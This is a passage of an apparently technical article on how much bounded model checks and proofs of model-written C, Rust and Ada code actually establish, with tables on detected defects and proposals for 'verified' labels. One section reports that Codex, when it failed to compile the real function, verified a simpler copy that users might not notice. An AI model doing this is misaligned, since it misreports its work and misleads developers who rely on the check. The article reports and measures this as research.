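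The environment models can be simple as well. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) studied memory-safety checks for 73 C functions in four operating systems for small devices. The checks required models of 113 called functions, and 76% of these models only had to return a value of the right type, without describing what the real function computed. A proof of functional correctness would usually need much more.

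These checks found 19 new defects, 17 of them out-of-bounds reads or writes. Maintainers have fixed five, each with a severity score above 8 on the ten-point scale for security vulnerabilities. Out-of-bounds accesses are a major source of exploitable flaws because an attacker who can write outside a buffer may be able to change what the program does next. According to AdaCore, a proof that an Ada program has no runtime errors guarantees that nobody can use a buffer or integer overflow to circumvent its control flow.

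Rust's compiler prevents many of these errors, but not all. Cook, Delmas and colleagues point out in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* that the library relies heavily on code marked `unsafe`, which the compiler cannot fully check and developers have validated mainly by testing. Ordinary Rust code written by a model depends on that library too.

### SPARK's five levels

SPARK users have had names for these differences for years. AdaCore and the defence company Thales developed a set of guidelines with five levels, which *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder* describes as running in order of increasing cost and benefit. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* defines them as follows:

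| Level | What it establishes | Where AdaCore recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code stays within the SPARK subset of Ada | As a step towards the other levels |
| Bronze | The program never reads uninitialised data, and data flows as intended | As much code as possible |
| Silver | The program has no runtime errors | Critical software, by default |
| Gold | Key integrity properties hold | Code with particular safety or security requirements |
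| Platinum | The code meets its full functional requirements | The parts with the strictest requirements |

An Ada version of the function that copies nothing could reach silver. A gold proof might also require that the destination always holds terminated text, and the function would still pass. It would fail at platinum, where the contract must require the copy itself. AdaCore notes that projects rarely reach platinum, and those that do usually reach it only for small parts of an application.

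A function can meet the Gold level and still be incorrect. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes two theorems that would fit this level, although the code is Rust. They concern a function that decides how far one round of a cryptographic procedure should shrink its data. The theorems show that the result never exceeds either a fixed maximum or the distance to the final size. Both limits matter for security, and an AI prover found both proofs. But a function that always returned zero would also satisfy both theorems, even though it would never shrink the data.

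A reader cannot tell from a log produced by GNATprove, the SPARK verifier, whether a project has reached silver or gold, because both levels use the same settings. The difference is in the contracts, which the reader has to inspect. Some properties are also hard to write as contracts. AdaCore's *Gold Level* mentions properties of whole sequences of events, such as a requirement that one step always follow another.

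Silver does not cover `Storage_Error`, the exception Ada raises when a program runs out of memory, or any procedure the programmer has told the prover to skip. These gaps matter more if a team relies on the proof to compile the program without Ada's runtime checks, as AdaCore suggests for speed. If one of the proof's assumptions then turns out to be false, the program no longer contains the check that would have stopped the error.

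### A transposed key in proved software

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) tested how far coding agents could get with SPARK. Agents based on GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and proved a collection of security software under human supervision, at what he estimates was a small fraction of the usual cost. The code totals 77,700 lines, including one component written by a person. GNATprove breaks a proof into individual conditions, called proof obligations, and it proved all 49,280 of them.

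| Component | Strongest proof | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | Function for SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519; mainly runtime errors for the post-quantum schemes | 34,820 |
| Hash map, written by a person | Function | 5,039 |
| TLS 1.3 and Matrix messaging client | Runtime errors | 3,496 |
| Certificate authority | Function for parsing; runtime errors for signatures | 2,696 |
| IKEv2, for virtual private networks | Runtime errors | 2,039 |
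| SSH, for remote login | Runtime errors | 1,190 |

The total does not show how much of the software's functionality has been proved correct. The hash map has about 2.8 obligations per line of code, compared with 0.3 for SSH. Philipp does not divide the cryptographic library's obligations into the two kinds. None of the network protocols has been proved to follow its standard or to be secure.

SSH contained a serious defect. The standard derives each encryption key by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped the second and third:

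$$\text{required: } \mathrm{HASH}(K \,\|\, H \,\|\, X \,\|\, \mathit{id}) \qquad \text{written: } \mathrm{HASH}(K \,\|\, X \,\|\, H \,\|\, \mathit{id})$$

K is the shared secret, H a hash of the opening exchange, X a letter that distinguishes the keys and *id* the session identifier. Both versions hash the same bytes in a different order, so no access goes out of bounds and no number overflows. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, succeeded because that stage doesn't use the derived keys, but the first encrypted packet failed. If the agent had tested its program only against another copy of the program, both sides would have derived the same wrong keys and the connection would have worked.

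The other defect was in FrodoKEM, a post-quantum encryption scheme with several parameter sets. The agent's encoder always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest set. All the runtime-error proofs succeeded, and the code passed the official test examples for that set. Test examples for the larger sets exposed the mistake.

The proofs for FrodoKEM and SSH covered only runtime errors, so neither defect contradicted anything GNATprove had checked, although Philipp presents the FrodoKEM encoder as a correct proof of a wrong specification. A contract based on the standard could have caught both defects. These are only the ones that Philipp's tests happened to reveal, and nobody knows how many others the collection contains.

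### Which bugs two tools found in VibeOS

A comparison on VibeOS shows which kinds of bugs a focus on runtime errors can miss. Sun and colleagues ran BMC-Agent and another system, FM-Agent, on its kernel. FM-Agent also infers a contract for each function, but a language model, not a solver, then judges whether the code satisfies it. The researchers reviewed the reports from both systems by hand and confirmed these bugs:

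| Kind of bug | BMC-Agent | FM-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric errors, such as integer overflow | 13 | 11 |
| Out-of-bounds accesses and invalid pointers | 7 | 2 |
| Broken API contracts and wrong order of operations | 0 | 6 |
| Errors in handling a data format | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 20 |

One of the six bugs in API contracts and ordering is in the function that plays sound. If the audio device rejects part of the data midway, the function still returns 0, its code for success. Returning 0 is valid C, so no runtime check fails, and the caller proceeds as if the sound had played.

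FM-Agent had a wider range but produced more false reports. Sun and colleagues confirmed 20 of its 120 candidates, or 17%, compared with 49% for BMC-Agent. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because BMC-Agent can report several bugs in one function while FM-Agent reports each function once. They also judged the reports from both systems after building one of the two themselves.

A bounded model checker can still find such bugs, despite the zero. BMC-Agent checks inferred postconditions as well as runtime errors, and the sound function would fail a postcondition requiring an error code after a rejected transfer. BMC-Agent's use on Linux drivers has led to 14 fixes in the official kernel. Most are for drivers that left clocks or power management in the wrong state after an operation failed, which no general rule of C forbids.

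## How many real defects do partial checks miss?

No check for runtime errors could have caught the swapped SSH key. But a check can also miss errors of the kinds it looks for, as the short-string harness and the 64-byte stub did with `copy_name`. Researchers have measured how often this happens by reintroducing defects that maintainers had fixed and counting how many the checks find.

### Eighty-nine old defects in four operating systems

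*Do Unit Proofs Work?* describes the larger of two such experiments, which used 73 functions from the operating systems Zephyr, RIOT, Contiki-NG and FreeRTOS. One researcher chose functions that had once contained a publicly reported memory-safety defect. Other members of the team received only the functions and wrote a unit proof for each. The team then undid the fixes, usually by removing the validation that a fix had added, and ran the unit proofs in CBMC.

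The writers knew that every function had contained a defect, but not what the defects were. Knowing this may have made them more persistent. To limit this effect, they followed a fixed rule and stopped once CBMC finished, the check covered every reachable line, and they had traced each reported violation either to a gap in their model or to a real bug.

| Result | Defects |
|---|---|
| Found by the unit proof as written | 66 |
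| Found after raising a loop bound | 4 |
| Found after adding another source file | 3 |
| Found after allowing longer strings | 1 |
| Missed because CBMC ran out of memory | 10 |
| Missed for other reasons | 5 |

The unit proofs as written found 74% of the defects. They found eight more after the researchers changed them, which raises the figure to 83%, but the researchers made those changes after learning which defect they had missed. Someone checking new code can't do that, so 74% is the better guide to how much assurance a pass gives.

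Of the five defects missed for other reasons, two involved the library function `sprintf`, which CBMC does not support. One appeared only when a timer fired, one was in a function that had changed too much since the fix, and the researchers could not explain why the last was missed.

Running out of memory is a less dangerous way to miss a defect, because the user can see that the check has not finished. For four of the ten defects, CBMC ran out of memory before the team had restored the defect. The original unit proof could not reach the other six, and CBMC ran out of memory only when the team added the file needed to expose them. A user who had not added that file would presumably have seen a pass. If so, the checks would have passed despite up to 19 of the 89 defects and given no answer for four others.

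When a check misses an error in a larger program, it is more likely to give no answer than to report the program as safe. Sun and colleagues ran several tools on 29 Linux driver programs from a verification contest, each with a known reachable error. CBMC alone found 10 of the errors and gave no answer for the other 19. When BMC-Agent chose how to split up the work, CBMC found 18 and gave no answer for 11. Neither set-up reported a faulty driver as safe, but another tool, ESBMC, did so once.

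### Why covering a copy loop does not reveal its overflow

Five of the eight defects that needed changes required larger bounds, and four of those five involved copying a string into a fixed-size buffer. The writers had started every loop at the lowest bound and raised it only if some line remained uncovered. The first iteration of a copying loop covers all its lines, so under this rule they had no reason to allow a second iteration.

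The faulty `copy_name` behaves the same way. A test with a one-character string covers every line, but the loop would need 31 more iterations to reach the bad write.

One of the defects, CVE-2023-6749, also appeared only when the string bound was raised to 32 from the unit proofs' default of 20. The faulty `copy_name` would also pass if strings were capped at 20 characters.

A low bound is enough for many other loops. Of the 92 loops in this study that needed a bound of their own, 58 needed only two or three. But loops that handle strings needed a bound as large as the longest string, in some cases 65. The loops for which a low bound is risky are therefore predictable, and the most obvious are those that fill a fixed-size buffer.

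After covering the code, AutoSOUP, which uses a language model to help write unit proofs, separately examines each loop that the current bound cuts short. It uses a model to assess whether more iterations could cause an error in a nearby memory access, and to estimate how many it would take from details such as the buffer's size. For `copy_name`, the correct estimate would be 32. AutoSOUP applies the new bound only if CBMC can still finish within its time and memory limits. Otherwise it only reports the bound.

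### Defects nobody had planted

*Do Unit Proofs Work?* reports 19 new defects found during the same work: nine in RIOT, five in Zephyr and five in Contiki-NG. It found none in FreeRTOS, probably because the developers had already checked the selected functions with unit proofs. That is encouraging, but it rests on only eight functions. One of the developers' proofs was also flawed, because it fixed the length of a network packet at an invalid value.

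If the method detected unknown defects as reliably as known ones, the 19 it found would be about three quarters of the total, and around seven more would remain in the same 73 functions. This estimate is rough because maintainers were still investigating most of the 19 when the study appeared.

### Sixty vulnerabilities and a coding agent

Amusuo and colleagues later ran a similar test with AutoSOUP in place of the human writers. They restored 60 known vulnerabilities, 20 each in Zephyr, RIOT and Contiki-NG, and compared three tools:

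- AutoSOUP exposed 40 of them, or 67%.
- Seeker, an existing verifier for incomplete C programs, exposed 25. It unrolled every loop 20 times, and it timed out on 23 of the 57 affected functions and stopped with an error on another 12.
- The coding agent Codex exposed 17, or 28%. Its prompt explained what a good unit proof must achieve but not how to choose the scope, bounds or environment model.

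Seeker produces no unit proofs or coverage reports to inspect, so the causes of its misses are unknown. For the other two, Amusuo and colleagues assigned a cause to each vulnerability:

| Result | AutoSOUP | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 40 | 17 |
| Unit proof did not compile | 3 | 6 |
| Unit proof did not check the intended function | 0 | 2 |
| Ran out of time or memory | 1 | 17 |
| Scope left out relevant code | 3 | 2 |
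| Loop bound too low | 1 | 0 |
| Inaccurate environment model | 2 | 14 |
| CBMC does not support the behaviour | 2 | 1 |
| Write stayed inside a larger record | 2 | 0 |
| Could not be triggered in the project | 6 | 1 |

The six cases in the last line are probably not misses. AutoSOUP reached the vulnerable code and identified what would make it fail, but found that callers or default settings prevented the failure. Without these cases, AutoSOUP exposed 40 of 54 vulnerabilities, again 74%. The agreement with the earlier study is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two teams overlap and the second set of vulnerabilities derives from the first.

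Widening AutoSOUP's scope to include neighbouring files did not help overall. With the wider scope, it exposed 39 vulnerabilities. The three misses caused by missing code were eliminated, but misses caused by loop bounds rose from one to three.

When Codex could not get the real function to compile or the check to finish, it often wrote a simpler copy and verified that instead, which its user might not notice. Codex delivered a unit proof for 98% of the functions, but only 32% of those proofs compiled and checked the intended code, compared with 93% for AutoSOUP. The table lists only two misses under that heading, so most of the invalid proofs that missed a vulnerability must be listed under another cause.

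Its assumptions also often excluded the states that triggered the vulnerability. The 17 cases that ran out of resources are easier to spot because they end without a verdict. Codex tended to start with large loop bounds and incomplete models, which both make a check harder to finish.

The number of verified properties did not indicate how much code a unit proof covered. Codex's valid unit proofs covered fewer lines on average than AutoSOUP's (58 against 109) but had more verified properties (465 against 370), because CBMC also counts properties in code that the check never reaches.

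AutoSOUP itself ran on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, so its advantage came largely from the procedure around the model, which gives the model one small task at a time and tests each answer before using it. Newer agents may need less of this support, since the GPT-6 Luna agent that worked on curl and libuv missed none of its three bugs.

AutoSOUP also reported many possible violations that nobody had planted. Amusuo and colleagues reviewed some of them and confirmed 20 new vulnerabilities that an outsider could trigger.

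### How far a pass should change a reader's mind

The chance that code is still defective after passing a check depends on how likely a defect was beforehand, as well as on the check's detection rate.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 functions contain a memory-safety defect. A check with a 74% detection rate finds 148 of them and passes the other 52. If it raises no false alarms, it also passes the 800 functions without a defect. Of the 852 functions that pass, 52 (about 6%) are defective.

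In general, if p is the chance of a defect before the check and d is the detection rate, the chance after a pass is

$$P(\text{defect} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

A shortcut is to multiply the odds of a defect by the miss rate. Here the odds start at 1 to 4, and multiplying by 0.26 gives about 1 to 15.

The 20% starting point is only an illustration, although the 19 new defects in 73 functions suggest that it is not absurd for code of this kind. The next table applies the formula to other starting points and to the detection rates from the two experiments:

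| Who wrote the unit proof | Detection rate | Defect after a pass, starting from 5% | From 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 74% | 1% | 6% | 21% |
| AutoSOUP | 67% | 2% | 8% | 25% |
| Codex | 28% | 4% | 15% | 42% |

If a function starts with a 20% risk of being defective, a pass from the researchers' method cuts that risk by more than two thirds, while a pass from Codex cuts it by only a quarter. Sun and colleagues checked 600 functions in VibeOS. If a program had that many functions and all of them passed, a 6% risk for each would still mean about 36 defective functions.

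The detection rates are also uncertain. With 89 defects, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%, which would put the 6% figure between 4% and 8%.

The calculation also counts every miss as a pass, including runs that gave no answer, though such a run should leave the reader's estimate roughly unchanged. Excluding these runs makes the biggest difference for Codex. Of its 60 runs, 23 failed to compile or ran out of resources. It exposed a vulnerability in 17 of the other 37, or 46%. If defect-free functions end without an answer equally often, a pass from Codex then leaves a risk of 12% instead of 15%.

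All these figures concern memory safety. The checks miss every defect outside that class, such as the SSH key or a copy function that copies nothing. The miss rate for these defects is 1, so passing the check doesn't change the odds that one is present.

The choice of functions may bias the result in either direction. Both experiments used defects that someone had found and reported, and undiscovered defects may be harder for a model checker to find too. But the functions in *Do Unit Proofs Work?* were larger and more complex than most in the same systems, so CBMC would probably run out of memory less often on typical ones.

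In that study, the writers finished their unit proofs before the defects were reintroduced. Any defect in newly generated code is there from the start, so whoever writes the unit proof may mistake it for a missing precondition. AutoSOUP and Codex were run on code that already contained the defects, so their results are a closer match for generated code, but neither had written the code it was checking. A model that writes both the function and the harness may build the same mistake into each, such as a wrong assumption about how long a string can be.

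### Evidence from generated code

Both experiments used code written by people. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have repeated them on model-written code with known defects and counted how many of those defects unit proofs miss.

Dantas and colleagues give some reason to expect similar results. They report that the security defects ESBMC finds in generated C resemble those in human-written code, such as buffer overflows, unchecked arithmetic and misused pointers. However, ESBMC checks for exactly these errors and would not detect a new kind, which weakens the evidence.

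The nearest measurement comes from *How secure is AI-generated Code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024), which compares shallower and deeper ESBMC checks on 1,000 small C programs written by language models. With each loop unrolled once, ESBMC found violations in 428 programs and passed 538. With no limit on unrolling and a different proof method, k-induction, it found violations in 519 and passed 416.

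The shallow check therefore flagged about 82% as many programs as the deeper one. If the deeper check also flagged all 428 programs that the shallow one did, then the 91 additional programs had either passed the shallow check or timed out. In that case, because only 21 programs timed out, the shallow check missed a violation in 70 to 91 of the 538 programs it passed, or 13% to 17%.

A single iteration probably detected so many violations because the most common ones in the full collection, null pointers and text input with no length limit, don't usually need a loop to run twice. A larger bound did not always help. With the same time limit, three iterations exposed violations in only 390 programs, because 94 checks timed out instead of 21.

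These results come from older models, including GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, and from complete programs that needed no harness. They also compare one ESBMC run with another, so they leave out every defect that both runs missed.

*Broken by Default* (2026), a study by the company Cobalt AI, tested six industry tools on a sample of model-written code. Together, the tools missed 97.8% of the vulnerabilities that Cobalt's own solver-based system had found. This figure does not measure how many vulnerabilities the solver-based system itself missed.

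The best available clue to how many defects unit proofs miss in generated code is the comparison of BMC-Agent and FM-Agent on VibeOS, because each tool's findings are a partial test of the other. FM-Agent found numeric, memory or data-format errors in 14 functions, and BMC-Agent had a confirmed bug in only four of them. FM-Agent had a confirmed bug in four of the 13 functions where BMC-Agent found bugs. Each tool missed most of what the other found, so there are probably more bugs that both missed.

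CBMC did not necessarily pass the other ten functions. BMC-Agent may have left the relevant check off, received no answer, or found a counterexample and dismissed it. Its settings matter. When Sun and colleagues reran it on 47 VibeOS functions with 11 confirmed bugs, using a fixed configuration instead of letting the agent choose which checks to run and which called functions to include, it found two of the bugs.

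## What should a "verified" label state, and how can a reader test it?

BMC-Agent found 11 bugs in those VibeOS functions with one set of settings and two with another, and a reader who sees only the word "verified" cannot tell which set was used. To avoid misleading readers, a label therefore has to include the choices that determined what the check could find.

### What the label needs to contain

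A "verified" label should first identify the exact code the checker read, for example by a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes whenever the file does. When Codex verified a simplified copy of a function, the copy's hash would not have matched the real file's.

The label should list the properties that the tool checked and those that were switched off, because most projects keep the default settings. In Kolyakov and colleagues' collection, the C projects enable 97% of CBMC's default checks but only 53% of its optional ones, and no Rust project enables any of Kani's optional checks. The defaults also depend on the tool's version, so the label should include the version and the full command. FreeRTOS, for example, still uses CBMC 5.95.1 and lacks some of the checks that version 6.0.0 turned on by default.

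A reader needs the loop bounds and the results of the unwinding assertions. For the environment, the label should list every input assumption and every stub, and mark the ones that somebody has proved against the real code. Many projects could already mark these. Of the 1,456 function models that Kolyakov and colleagues identified, about half were contracts that the project had verified. Another 39% were stand-ins written directly in harness files, which a reader would have to judge individually.

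The remaining items are coverage and any checks that ended without an answer.

### Two labels for the repaired string copy

Here is a short label for the repaired `copy_name`:

> Formally verified with CBMC: no memory errors found, 100% line coverage.

Even if all of this is true, it would also be true of the faulty version when checked with the harness that admits only strings shorter than 32 characters.

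A complete label might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Pass, with no timeouts or tool errors |
| Code | `copy_name` in `names.c`, with hashes of the source file and the harness |
| Checked | Array bounds, pointers, signed overflow, division by zero, invalid shifts |
| Not checked | Whether the function copies the text; memory leaks; CBMC's other optional checks |
| Loops | At most 31 iterations; unwinding assertions passed |
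| Inputs | Source: any terminated string of up to 39 characters. Destination: a separate buffer of exactly 32 bytes |
| Callers | Nobody has shown that they meet these conditions |
| Stubs | None |
| Coverage | Every line of `copy_name` |
| Tool | CBMC 6.10.0 with `--unwind 32`, modelling a 64-bit processor |

For the faulty function and its short-string harness, the entry for inputs would read "fewer than 32 characters". A reader who knows that some names are longer would see the problem. The complete label also shows that someone still needs to confirm the size of the callers' buffers and test that the function copies the string, though it doesn't make the check any stronger.

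### Why the tool's summary is not enough

CBMC's count of verified properties cannot replace the coverage entry, because it includes properties in code that the check never reaches. When Amusuo and colleagues let AutoSOUP include neighbouring source files, the average count per unit proof more than tripled, to 1,185, while the number of covered lines rose by only about a third, to 147.

Counting the harnesses in a repository can also mislead. The Rust library zerocopy has 61 unit proofs, but its developers have disabled 12 of them in automated checks because they take too long. A label should list those 12 as inconclusive.

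BMC-Agent has a separate outcome for such cases. Sun and colleagues define three:

- **Verified clean** means that the checker found no violation within the bounds, given the specification, assumptions and stubs in the query.
- **Counterexample** means that it found one, which BMC-Agent then tries to validate.
- **Inconclusive** covers unresolved timeouts, tool errors and code that the checker could not translate into a formula.

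A success is also inconclusive if there were no conditions to check. An old version of CBMC reports such a success for the `copy_name` harness when run without flags. This rule does not detect contradictory assumptions, which still require an `assert(false)` probe.

After a timeout or an error, BMC-Agent tries again with different settings, and may substitute a stub for a function it had analysed in full. If the second attempt passes with that stub, the result depends on one more contract than the original plan did, so a label has to describe the run that passed.

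### Changing the code to test the check

Mutation testing measures what a check can detect. Someone makes a small change to the code, called a mutant, and runs the check again. If the check still passes, either the change made no difference to the program's behaviour or the check cannot detect that kind of error.

The next table lists five changes to the repaired `copy_name`, with results worked out by hand. All three checks allow 40 loop iterations. The third also asserts that `dst` holds the first 31 characters of `src`, or all of `src` if it is shorter, followed by a terminator.

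| Change | Memory check, fewer than 32 characters | Memory check, up to 39 characters | Memory and content check, up to 39 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i < 31` becomes `i < 32` | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| `i < 31` becomes `i < 30` | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Delete `dst[i] = src[i];` | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Delete `dst[i] = '\0';` | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| `i < 31` becomes `i != 31` | No change in behaviour | No change in behaviour | No change in behaviour |

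The first change restores the original bug, and the short-string harness fails to detect it. The `assert(false)` probe and the coverage report had shown no problem with that harness. The last change is an equivalent mutant. Since `i` starts at 0 and rises by one, both conditions stop the loop at 31, and no correct check could distinguish them.

Groce, Ahmed and colleagues, in *How Verified (or Tested) is My Code?*, used this method on a CBMC harness for quicksort. Of the 81 mutants they generated, 71 passed the check with arrays of one element, 26 with up to two elements, and eight with up to three. A rough way to choose a bound from such counts is to raise it until the check catches no more mutants. This can be slow, since checking the last eight with arrays of up to four elements took nearly nine hours.

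Two of the eight surviving mutants only changed the constant in an endless loop, and five altered a comparison in a corner case. The last one replaced a swap with a copy, so sorting could lose one number and duplicate another. The harness missed this because it checked only that the output was in order. Groce and colleagues caught the mutant by adding a check that the output contains the same values as the input.

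They then mutated the repaired harness. One altered version compared each element only with the first, instead of with the one before it. This version would accept many unsorted arrays, but it caught only four fewer mutants than the full harness. A specification can therefore have a large gap even when the harness catches only slightly fewer mutants.

The score can also be too high. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a Java method that swaps the case of a letter. A language model wrote a specification that covers only lowercase letters and requires only that the result be some capital letter. The verifier OpenJML accepted it. On 33 mutants, this specification scored 36%. An exact specification scored 94%, the maximum possible because two mutants were equivalent to the original method. An empty specification still scored 9%, because OpenJML could not prove a range check in the mutated code.

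Set-up errors can inflate the score much further. *GateTruth* (2026), a study of hardware-design benchmarks, reports such an error in its own software. Every mutant failed because the test files were missing, and the program counted all 11 as caught. Running the unmodified code first, and requiring it to pass, prevents this. Someone also has to look at why each mutant failed. If the check of `copy_name` allowed only 31 iterations, the first mutant would fail an unwinding assertion and not the pointer check.

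Sorting the undetected mutants takes the most work. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) tested specifications from 794 programs in the verification language Dafny. They examined some of the undetected mutants by hand and found five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines of code. *DafnyCert* (2026) notes that MutDafny also produces many equivalent mutants, which take a long time to rule out.

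Some surviving mutants are acceptable even when they change what the code does. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of real software issues with machine-checked proofs, the specifications rejected 25,163 of 25,457 mutants. Some of the 294 survivors changed values that were deliberately left unspecified.

A check limited to memory errors will still pass after most changes to what a function does, and a label can use such a change to show what the check misses. "This check would still pass if the function copied nothing" is easier to understand than a list of CBMC flags.

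### Facts attached to generated code

*VIVERRA* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) attaches a separate label to each property. A language model writes a list of properties and a C program from an English description, then adds the properties to the program as assertions. CBMC and ESBMC check each assertion, usually with a limit of five iterations per loop and 60 seconds per attempt. If an assertion fails or times out when checked on its own, the tool checks it again, assuming that all the earlier assertions hold.

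The developer receives the program with the proven assertions translated into English comments. The tag `//FACT [k=5]` marks an assertion that held within five iterations, and `cond` marks one that depends on other assertions. GPT-5.1 wrote 514 assertions across 17 tasks, including bubble sort and a sudoku program. The checkers proved 474 of them outright and five conditionally.

The developer does not see the other 35. For one program, the developer sees nine facts but not the 14 assertions that the checkers rejected. Wu and colleagues attribute those rejections to imprecision in the verification tool and found no bugs behind them, but a reader of the comments would not know that the rejections had needed investigating.

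A more serious problem is that the code the tool checks differs from the code it delivers. The language model first shortens the loops by reducing the constants that limit them. For example, the bubble sort task allows 100 numbers, but the checkers analyse a version whose loops run at most five times. The comments then go into the original program. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a property can hold in the reduced program and fail in the delivered one.

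For example, if the model changed `i < 32` to `i < 5` in the faulty `copy_name` but left the buffer at 32 bytes, the last write would go no further than `dst[5]` and the memory check would pass. A comment saying the check passed would then appear above the original loop, which still overflows.

To test whether the comments help people, Wu and colleagues wrote ten multiple-choice questions about the programs and gave them to crowdworkers with a background in information technology. Each person saw one program, with or without comments, and had three minutes. Across 400 completed surveys, accuracy was higher with comments on eight questions and the same on the other two. On a question about the order in which a program prints its results, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%.

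This shows that people read short statements about code and use them. But each question was based on one of the facts in the comments, so participants who saw the comments had the relevant information in front of them. The questions did not test whether anyone understood what `k=5` excludes, or whether the comments made people overconfident about the rest of the program. Wu and colleagues warn that partial specifications may mislead users in this way.

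### Would anyone read the long version?

A ten-row label is a lot to read for a function of a few lines, and the label for a large program would have thousands of rows. A grade is quicker to read. SPARK's assurance levels, for example, reduce a result to one word, but that word describes the property verified and doesn't cover loop bounds or stubs.

A short label for a bounded check needs to state the property and, separately, which executions the result covers. Four grades would be enough for coverage: no result, executions up to a bound, every execution that the harness allows, and every execution of the program. The repaired `copy_name` would get "memory safety, every execution that the harness allows". If the two parts were merged into one score, readers couldn't distinguish a function that copies correctly up to 20 characters from one that never overflows but may copy nothing.

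A label should begin with the short version and attach the full record for anyone who has to rely on the result. A script can work out the grade from the record, and should automatically lower it for an unproven stub or a disabled unwinding assertion. The Viverra study gives some support for leading with a short statement, although it did not compare labels of different lengths. Its `k=5` tag also shows that a label can be too short, because the tag doesn't indicate that the checkers analysed a modified program.

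### When one model writes everything

A model can build the same mistake into a function and its harness, so someone else should decide what the function must do, which inputs it must accept, and which checks are compulsory before the model starts. A published standard or an official set of test examples can serve the same purpose, like the examples that exposed the FrodoKEM error.

The results, coverage and tool version should come directly from the logs of a run that the model does not control. The model can explain them, but it should not be the only source for them.

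BMC-Agent partly separates these roles. Ordinary code builds the harness from the language model's proposals. A fixed rule includes certain small functions in full, so the model cannot replace them with stubs. But the model still chooses the optional checks and the loop bounds, so the solver's result may be correct for a check that is too narrow.

Assumptions and stubs often depend on how the code turns out, so nobody can settle all of them in advance. They need a reviewer who did not write them. *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (Cofer, 2012) describes how the avionics company Rockwell Collins used independent review for cockpit display software. Engineers stored each English requirement next to its formal version, and independent reviewers checked that the two had the same meaning. A second language model could do an initial review of this kind, but it may misread the request the same way the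 first model did.

### What aviation requires

Commercial aircraft software follows the DO-178C standard, whose supplement DO-333 sets out when formal analysis may replace testing. According to Cofer, DO-333 requires notations with a precise mathematical meaning, documentation that the method never reports a property as true when it may be false, and a justification for every assumption. A bounded result presented as covering all executions would fail the second requirement.

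Testers normally measure how much of the code their tests execute, in order to find gaps in the tests, missing requirements and code that serves no purpose. That measure does not apply to a proof. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe the four activities that DO-333 requires instead:

- **Cover.** Every requirement has a proof, and the team knows, understands and has justified every assumption.
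- **Complete.** The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
- **Dataflow.** The outputs depend only on the inputs that the design intended.
- **Extraneous.** A review, or an analysis other than a formal one, looks for code that corresponds to no requirement.

The team must also show that what it proved about the source code still holds for the compiled program. Airbus has met these requirements for parts of the software on the A380, A350 and A400M, where proofs of individual C functions replaced some unit tests. Its engineers verify each assumption and analyse the compiler's output. An independent reviewer reads the source to find code that can never run.

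Under these rules, the complete label for `copy_name` would not be enough to drop the function's unit tests, because nobody has justified the assumption about the callers' buffers and the check doesn't specify what `dst` should contain.

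## What does a full deductive proof add, and what does it leave open?

A deductive proof of `copy_name` closes the gap about what `dst` should contain and turns the assumption about buffers into an obligation on every caller. It begins with a contract. Let n be the length of the source string. The precondition requires `src` to be a terminated string, `dst` to have room for 32 bytes, and the two not to overlap in memory. The postcondition requires `dst` to hold the longest prefix of `src` that fits, followed by a terminator. With m = min(n, 31), that is

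$$\bigl(\forall k.\ 0 \le k < m \Rightarrow dst[k] = src[k]\bigr) \;\wedge\; dst[m] = 0$$

The proof also needs a loop invariant. For the repaired loop, which continues while `i < 31` and `src[i]` is not the terminator, this one is enough:

$$0 \le i \le m \;\wedge\; \bigl(\forall k.\ 0 \le k < i \Rightarrow dst[k] = src[k]\bigr)$$

In words, `i` never passes the point where the copy should stop, and the loop has already copied every character before `i`.

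### Three obligations

From the contract and the invariant, a verifier generates three claims that it has to prove:

1. **The invariant holds at entry.** At the start `i` is 0, which lies between 0 and m, and there are no characters before position 0 to compare.
2. **Each iteration preserves the invariant.** Suppose the invariant holds and the loop runs again. Then `i` is below 31, and it is also below n because `src[i]` is not the terminator. So `i` is below m, and after the increment it is at most m. The loop body has just copied the character at the old position, so everything before the new `i` matches.
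3. **The invariant implies the postcondition at exit.** If the loop stopped because `i` reached 31, then m is 31 too. If it stopped at the terminator, then `i` equals n, and so does m. Either way `i` equals m, and the last line writes the terminator to `dst[m]`.

None of these steps depends on how many iterations came before, so the proof needs no unwinding bound. The steps assume that the loop ends, so termination must be proved separately. Here, 31 − `i` falls by one in each iteration and cannot drop below zero.

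Different mistakes break different obligations:

| Mistake in the code | Obligation that fails |
|---|---|
| `i` starts at 1 | Entry, because nothing has copied the first character |
| `i < 31` becomes `i < 32` | Preservation, because a string of 32 characters takes `i` from 31 to 32 |
| The copying line is missing | Preservation, because `dst[i]` need not match `src[i]` |
| `i < 31` becomes `i < 30` | Exit, because `i` stops at 30 when m is 31 |

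The condition about overlap is easy to forget. If `dst` began one byte after `src`, each write would replace the next character the loop reads, and a short name would turn into 31 copies of its first letter. The harnesses for `copy_name` did not cover this case because they declared two separate arrays. A proof attempt exposes the omission because, without the condition, a write to `dst` might change `src`, and the second obligation fails.

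As with k-induction, though, an obligation can also fail for correct code because the invariant is too weak.

### What the proof gains

For `copy_name`, a bounded check that also asserts the contents of `dst` establishes nearly as much as the proof, because the loop never reads past the 32nd character. A proof adds more for code without a fixed limit, such as a function that sorts lists of any length, because it covers every length and a bounded check covers lists only up to some size.

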